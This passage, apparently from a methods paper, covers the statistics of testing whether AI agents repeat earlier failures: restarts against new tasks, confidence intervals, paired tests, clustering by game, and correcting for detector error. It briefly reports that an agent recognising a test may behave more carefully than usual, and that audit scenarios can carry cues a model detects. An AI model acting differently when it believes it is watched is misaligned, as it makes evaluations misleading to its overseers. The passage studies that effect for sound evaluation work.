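The calculation assumes that runs are independent and that the error is equally likely in every sibling. The second assumption is probably wrong in many cases. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates many scenarios for one kind of behaviour. Of 50 scenarios run five times each, some consistently produced the behaviour, some consistently did not, and the rest varied from run to run. In *Memphis*, one agent made the same mistake in all three rounds on one random seed, and a different mistake on another. Task success can be just as uneven. The coding agent that Shen and colleagues studied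 most closely solved 77 of 150 tasks in all eight attempts and never solved 28.

Error rates that differ between siblings can change the verdict, even when the average rate is the same. If an agent makes the error in 90% of runs on one sibling and never on the other two, its average rate is still 30%, but the verdict will almost always be "weak". Three errors in nine runs lead to "agent behavior" if they fall in three different siblings and "weak" if they all fall in one.

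The published verdicts suggest that some errors recur much more often than others. If all 94 errors had the same chance of recurring in each run, that chance would have to be about 7% for half of them to recur in no sibling. At that rate, only about 10% would have received the verdict "agent behavior", but 21% did.

A tester can avoid most of these problems by publishing the number of errors and runs for each sibling alongside the verdict. Gupta and colleagues report the share of runs that a judge scores at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. They also compared the judge's scores with their own on 40 transcripts and found a rank correlation of 0.86 for the best judge. Their rates don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the model that runs each scenario tries to elicit it.

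### New tasks compared with restarts

**Control.** A restart can hold the situation fixed and change one thing. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that to blame an agent's history for a failure, one should restore the same state, change only that history, and let the agent continue. *ReplayRCA* (2026) adds a placebo. It replaces one of the agent's actions, lets the agent continue, and compares the result with continuations in which the original action went through the same restart procedure. A sibling task offers no such control, because it differs from the original in many ways at once.

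The control depends on restoring the environment accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but at a tool failure rate of 20% they diverged from the live run in 20 of the 24 states because the copies had restarted the sequence of random numbers from the beginning. Saving the position in that sequence fixed the problem. A tester who compared the copies only with each other would have missed it.

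Restarts have an advantage in realism if the recorded episode comes from real use, but not if it comes from a benchmark, where the original task was artificial. Realism matters because an agent that recognises a test may be more careful than usual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which covers the same experiments as Williams and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed real conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for actual traffic. It classified traditional evaluations, mostly synthetic ones, as tests almost 100% of the time. Newly built tasks may also be recognisable as tests. Anthropic notes that the system prompts, tools and codebases generated by Petri, its automated auditing tool, often contain signs that a capable model can detect.

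Testing one explanation requires building and checking three tasks, then doing nine complete runs. The configurations in *ProbeAgent* averaged between 112,000 and 3.49 million input tokens per run on a fixed set of tasks, so nine runs at those rates would use about 1 million to 31 million. Restarting a recorded run nine times would usually use fewer tokens because each restart begins partway through, but some recordings can't be restarted. Shen and colleagues could replay only 70 of the 94 coding runs they tried.

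Restarts suit operational errors because the tester can return the agent to the point where it chose wrongly and check its next few actions. In a new task, the agent may never face that choice.

New tasks are often better for testing strategic errors. An agent starts a sibling without a prefix, so it has to make its own plan, and the tester doesn't have to decide where a gradual failure began. In several tasks, *ProbeAgent* found that the agent kept researching until the run ended and never created the required JSON file. No single search was wrong, and cutting the run halfway through would leave much of the excessive research in the prefix. However, the judge has to recognise the same bad plan in a different task. *ProbeAgent* doesn't report separate results for operational and strategic errors, so it is unclear how well its judge does this.

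### When to use both

A restart is enough to test whether one particular failure will recur. Using both methods is worth the effort when the tester has to decide whether to correct a single fact or a general habit, because the combined results help with that decision.

| After a restart | In new tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the error | Repeats the error | The agent has a general habit |
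| Repeats the error | Avoids the error | Something in the recorded situation or prefix prompts it, or the agent never reached the trigger in the new tasks |
| Avoids the error | Repeats the error | The agent has learned about the old case without learning the general lesson |
| Avoids the error | Avoids the error | The agent has learned the lesson, or the original error was bad luck |

A sensible first step is to restart an agent that has no memory of the failure. If the error almost never recurs, sibling tasks are probably a poor use of the budget. If it does recur, the tester can build siblings and, for operational errors, start the agent close to the trigger. For the forgotten file, the sibling could begin with the calculation already done. The agent is then much more likely to reach the decision, but the shorter task may also make the file harder to forget.

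*ProbeAgent* never shows the agent its earlier failure, so "agent behavior" means that an error recurs across tasks, not that the agent ignored a lesson. To find out whether the agent learns from the failure, the tester has to run the same sibling tasks with and without the failed episode in the agent's memory. BenchTrace does something similar when the signal episode comes from a different game, but Huang and colleagues still restart the agent from a recorded episode. With siblings, the agent also has to recognize on its own that the old lesson applies to a task it has never seen.

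## Sample size, detector error and confidence intervals

Suppose an agent with a memory avoids the repeated GO WEST in *Detective*, while the same agent without a memory does not. If each version ran only once, this is weak evidence that the memory helped, because an agent that avoids the failure half the time, with or without a memory, would produce the same result in a quarter of such comparisons.

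### Running each case more than once

Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, used a better design to test proposed fixes for an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. They chose a decision point in a recorded play, restored the game and the model's conversation to that point, and ran ten continuations with the fix and ten without. Both arms had the same token budget, and they wrote down the outcomes and decision rules before each round.

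In one round, all four recorded plays failed after spending at least 82,000 tokens on the level. Without any fix, 19 of 40 continuations from those plays completed the level on a budget of at most 60,000 tokens. A useless fix tested on a single continuation would therefore have looked successful about half the time.

One fix was to tell the model about a colour that had appeared briefly on the board. At one point in a game called VC33, this raised completions from 9 of 20 to 17 of 20 over two rounds. At three points in other games, the model completed 14 of 30 both with and without the fix. The researchers had designed the fix after studying VC33, so the result there is weak evidence that it works elsewhere.

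A test of repeated failures can use the same design with recurrence as the outcome. Completion is a poor substitute for recurrence. In some recorded plays of another game, the player had walked to the goal before visiting a required tile. A reminder about an earlier event raised completions from 12 of 20 to 16 of 20, but the model visited the tile before the goal in 8 of 20 continuations both with and without the reminder.

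Twenty continuations took 20 to 35 minutes on one graphics processor and generated 0.6 to 0.9 million tokens. Ten continuations per arm still give only a rough estimate for a single case. If the agent avoids the failure in 5 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its avoidance rate runs from 24% to 76%.

For an average over many cases, new cases are usually worth more than extra continuations. With N cases and R continuations of each, the variance of the average is

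(σ_b² + σ_w²/R) / N,

where σ_b² is the variance between cases and σ_w² is the average variance between continuations of the same case. Suppose an agent avoids half of the failures 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. The table gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the average.

| Cases | Continuations of each | Total continuations | Standard error (percentage points) |
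|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |

Many real tasks are at least this uneven. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a coding agent ran eight times on each of 128 tasks, never solving 83 of them and always solving 10. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) therefore recommends running each problem two or three times in a pilot, then spending the remaining budget on more problems.

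Repeated continuations are more useful for deciding whether a memory prevents one particular failure. They also help when both arms use the same cases, because differences in difficulty between cases partly cancel and a larger share of the remaining noise comes from variation between continuations.

### Intervals and the number of cases needed

The failure avoidance rates (FARs) that Huang and colleagues reported on Jericho at distance 10, with the same signal and test episode, seem to come from only about a dozen cases each. The Wilson interval suits such small samples. If p is the observed share, n the number of cases and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

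[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

| Framework | Inferred count | FAR (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 of 12 | 8.3 | 1.5% to 35% |
| ReMem | 4 of 11 | 36.4 | 15% to 65% |

The more familiar interval, p ± 1.96 standard errors, would run from −7% to 24% for ReAct. It has zero width if every case has the same outcome. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) found that such intervals are too narrow for small samples. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals performed well.

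To compare two agents, the tester should calculate an interval for the difference between them or test that difference directly, because the agents' separate intervals can overlap even when one agent is better. If the two groups above were separate samples, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.15. With so few cases, a gap of 28 points could easily be due to chance.

To plan a study, the tester chooses the smallest difference worth detecting. The number of independent cases needed in each arm is approximately

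n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and m is their mean. This gives 80% power, meaning that if the rates really differ by this much, a test at the 5% level will detect it in 80% of studies.

| Rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 93 |
| 30% and 43% | 214 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,376 |
| 30.1% and 31.8% | About 11,600 |

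The second row is roughly the gap between ReAct and ReMem on Jericho with Qwen3-32B, and the last row is the gap between ReAct and MemRL. BenchTrace's 471 Jericho cases would be enough to detect the ReMem gap if they were independent, but they are realistically too few to detect the MemRL gap.

Rerunning the same agent can also produce differences larger than that. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on the same 500 tasks, and each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one setup at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of tasks, depending on the run.

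### Cases from the same game or episode

The 471 Jericho cases come from 242 recorded episodes of only six games. Cases from the same episode share part of their history, and cases from the same game share rooms, puzzles and often the useful lesson. An agent that misunderstands *Detective* may fail many of that game's cases for that one reason.

The design effect measures how much this reduces the information in a sample. For groups of equal size, it is

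1 + (g − 1)ρ,

where g is the number of cases in a group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if cases in the same group are no more alike than other cases. With six games, g is about 78.5. Even a ρ of 0.05 would give a design effect of 4.9, so the 471 cases would contain about as much information as 97 independent ones.

The BenchTrace paper does not report ρ, which may be smaller. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents that program inside a game engine, found an average correlation of zero between tasks set in the same game location. Allowing for the grouping increased its standard errors by only 6%. Testers should therefore measure the correlation before assuming it matters.

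Different random seeds don't guarantee independent runs either. Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-to-Capability*, had an agent play twenty games of Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. Each game used a different seed, but the twenty games contained only four distinct sequences of moves. The agent missed every available win. The 95% interval for its success rate is 0% to 16% if the games are counted as twenty independent failures, but 0% to 49% if they are counted as four. Ban and colleagues needed only one example of the fault, so the repetition doesn't undermine their argument, but it would matter in an estimate of FAR.

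The cluster bootstrap is a common way to allow for grouping. The tester repeatedly draws whole games at random, with replacement, recalculates the result each time, and uses the spread of results as the confidence interval. Six games are too few for this to work well, so the tester should publish results for each game, and a study that aims to generalise to other games needs more than six.

### Comparing two arms on the same cases

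When both arms use the same cut episodes, the tester should compare them case by case. The exact McNemar test does this for yes/no results. It ignores cases where both arms avoid the failure or both repeat it. Let b be the number of cases where only the agent with memory avoids the failure, and c the number where only the agent without memory does. If the memory makes no difference, each of these b + c cases is equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

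Suppose FAR is 30% without a memory and 43% with one, on 100 shared cases.

| Only the agent with a memory avoids the failure (b) | Only the agent without one does (c) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.02 |
| 33 | 20 | 0.10 |

The gain is 13 points in every row, but the evidence ranges from very strong to weak. If a paper publishes only the two FARs, readers cannot tell which row applies.

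Pairing two models' results by task can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed to compare them. With 84 tasks and 16 attempts at each, *OpenGameEval* could typically detect a difference of 9.2 points between two models with pairing, but only 18.3 points without it. Halving the detectable difference without pairing would take about four times as many tasks.

With one continuation in each arm, the seven cases in the middle row's second column don't show that the memory caused seven failures, because two runs of an unchanged agent can also end differently. Ban and colleagues ran an agent twice with an empty memory on the same board positions, and it chose different moves in 46.7% of them. With memories loaded, its moves differed from the empty-memory agent's in 59.8% to 78.2% of positions. Without the second empty-memory run, they might have attributed all of those differences to memory.

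If each case has several continuations, the tester can calculate the difference in avoidance rates for each case and then average the differences. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) similarly keeps each task's results together by resampling whole tasks. Entering ten continuations of one case into a McNemar test as if they were ten cases would greatly overstate the evidence.

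The McNemar test also assumes that the cases are independent. A cautious alternative is to treat each game as one unit, swap the two arms' labels in whole games, and compare the actual result with the results after swapping. With six games, there are only 64 possible arrangements of the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03.

### What BenchTrace's validation can tell us

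These intervals assume that the recurrence detector is always right. BenchTrace's detector matched 108 (81.8%) of the 132 verdicts on which a person and a model agreed, with a kappa of 0.538. These figures imply that about 61% agreement would be expected by chance. The 132 cases came from a sample of 180. From each environment, the sample included 20 cases that the detector had labelled as repeated and 10 that it had labelled as avoided.

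Depending on the 48 disputed cases, the detector's accuracy could be anywhere from 60% (108 of 180), if it was wrong on all of them, to 87% (156 of 180), if it was right on all of them.

The fixed 2:1 ratio can also make the detector's accuracy on the sample differ from its accuracy in a full test. The two match only if the detector labels about two-thirds of all cases as repeated, or is equally accurate on both labels. With Qwen3-32B, the detector labelled 85% of ReAct's AlfWorld cases as repeated, but only 42% of its web shopping cases.

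To correct FAR, a tester needs to know how many of the 24 errors were false matches and how many were missed repeats. The published accuracy and kappa fit 2 false matches and 22 missed repeats just as well as the reverse. If the detector reported a recurrence rate of 70%, the true rate would be about 83% in the first case and 58% in the second.

A better validation sample would cover every environment and failure class, and the tester would record how likely each case was to be chosen. A third reader should settle disagreements. In another part of their study, Aioanei and colleagues had a model read 32 failed plays and decide whether the agent had tested its theory of the game before relying on it. A second reading, made without access to the first, differed on 15 plays and was more favorable to the agent in all 15. Excluding those 15 plays would have hidden this consistent difference.

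Neither the people assigning labels nor a model judge should see the detector's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the model judge's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it.

### Correcting for detector error

Sensitivity is the share of real repeats that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of real avoidances that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true recurrence rate is r, the detector will report

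observed = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r).

Solving for r gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

r = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects the rate a model judge reports for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If a recurrence detector had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the same correction would change ReAct's observed recurrence on Jericho from 70% to (0.70 − 0.20)/0.70, or 71%, and ReMem's from 57% to (0.57 − 0.20)/0.70, or 53%. The gap between them would grow from 13 points to nearly 19.

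The correction widens the gap without making it stronger evidence, because it divides both the gap and its chance error by 0.7. Uncertainty about the detector's sensitivity and specificity increases the error further. If the 70% comes from 471 independent cases, the uncorrected interval is about ±4 points. If the tester estimated sensitivity from 100 real repeats and specificity from 50 real avoidances, the variance formula in Lee and colleagues gives about ±10 points for the corrected rate.

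The correction can also fail when there are too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one dataset had only three labelled examples for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a practical way to include uncertainty from both the sample and the detector's error rates. It estimates how often reviewers of the same scientific paper make similar comments, using a classifier that recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The method resamples the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity and using them to correct the estimate. To measure repeated failures, a tester would resample games instead.

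Operational and strategic errors need separate corrections because BenchTrace's detector is less accurate on strategic ones. In the invented example below, the detector has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.9 for operational errors, and 0.8 and 0.6 for strategic ones. Each agent has equal numbers of both types.

| Recurrence rate (%) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Operational, true | 40 | 80 |
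| Strategic, true | 80 | 40 |
| Overall, true | 60 | 60 |
| Overall, observed | 58 | 67 |
| Overall, with one pooled correction | 53 | 67 |
| Overall, with a correction for each class | 60 | 60 |

The two agents repeat failures at the same rate, but their detected rates differ by 9 points. Correcting both rates with the pooled sensitivity (0.875) and specificity (0.75) widens the gap to 14 points. Only correcting each agent's rate with its own sensitivity and specificity recovers the true rates.

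The detector's errors may also differ between agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that applying the same correction to two models can reverse their ranking. One judge had a combined score (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's biology answers and 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Testers should therefore label some continuations from every agent, and treat the corrected rates with great caution if this score is low or clearly differs between agents.

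### Rates calculated only on some cases

Some studies calculate recurrence only on cases that passed an earlier stage. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for repairing an agent's memory after a bad entry has caused a wrong answer. A case counts as recovered if the agent answers correctly after the repair. The researchers rerun the final request with the repaired memory, and recurrence is the share of recovered cases in which the answer is wrong again.

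The table compares results on 150 cases for the paper's method and for one in which a language model plans the repair. The last row is calculated from the published percentages.

| Result | Their method | Repair planned by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 128 (85.3%) | 116 (77.3%) |
| Failed again | 34 of 128 (26.6%) | 14 of 116 (12.1%) |
| Recovered and stayed correct | 94 of 150 (62.7%) | 102 of 150 (68.0%) |

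Their method recovers more cases at first, but fewer of them stay correct. Each method ran only once, so the final difference of eight cases is too small to show that the alternative is better. Still, the comparison shows that neither the recovery rate nor the recurrence rate alone is enough to choose between the methods.

A harder set of 50 cases gives a more extreme example. Deleting the agent's entire memory led to no recurrences, the best result of any method, but it recovered only three cases and failed at the first stage in the other 47. The 95% confidence interval for 0 recurrences in 3 cases is 0% to 56%. Wang and colleagues warn that recurrence should be read together with recovery.

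The average also hides a large difference between types of fault. When the fault was an outdated entry that should have been removed, the method recovered 32 of 34 cases, but 25 of those 32 failed again. When the entry contained a corrupted value, the method recovered 34 of 42 cases, and none failed again. The same method would therefore have had a much higher recurrence rate on a benchmark with a larger share of outdated entries.

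The same problem arises if a tester calculates FAR only for cases where the agent survived, reached the relevant room or diagnosed the signal episode correctly. The tester then compares agents with different survival or diagnosis rates on different cases.

### Reporting checklist

1. Before running any agent, write down the main comparison, the smallest difference worth detecting, and the number of cases needed.
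2. Publish the number of games, recorded episodes, test cases and continuations per case, for each arm and failure class.
3. State the model version, temperature, step or token limit, and the source of the prefixes.
4. List every excluded or undecided case with the reason, and show how FAR would change if all the undecided cases were repeats or all were avoidances.
5. Include an arm with no memory that starts from the same cut points, and run it twice if the budget allows.
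6. Give counts as well as percentages, with Wilson intervals where cases are few and independent.
7. For each paired comparison, publish the number of cases in which both arms, neither arm, or only one arm avoided the failure.
8. Group the cases by game when calculating intervals, and publish each game's results.
9. Explain how validation cases were chosen and how disagreements were settled, and give the number of correct detections, false matches, missed repeats and correct avoidances for each class.
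10. Report recurrence before and after correction, with an interval that includes the uncertainty about the detector.
11. For any rate based on a subset, state how many cases are in the subset, and give the corresponding result for all cases.
12. Report the failure repeat count, the task score and the number of early deaths from the same continuations as FAR.
13. Release the continuations and the detector's verdicts so that others can check them.
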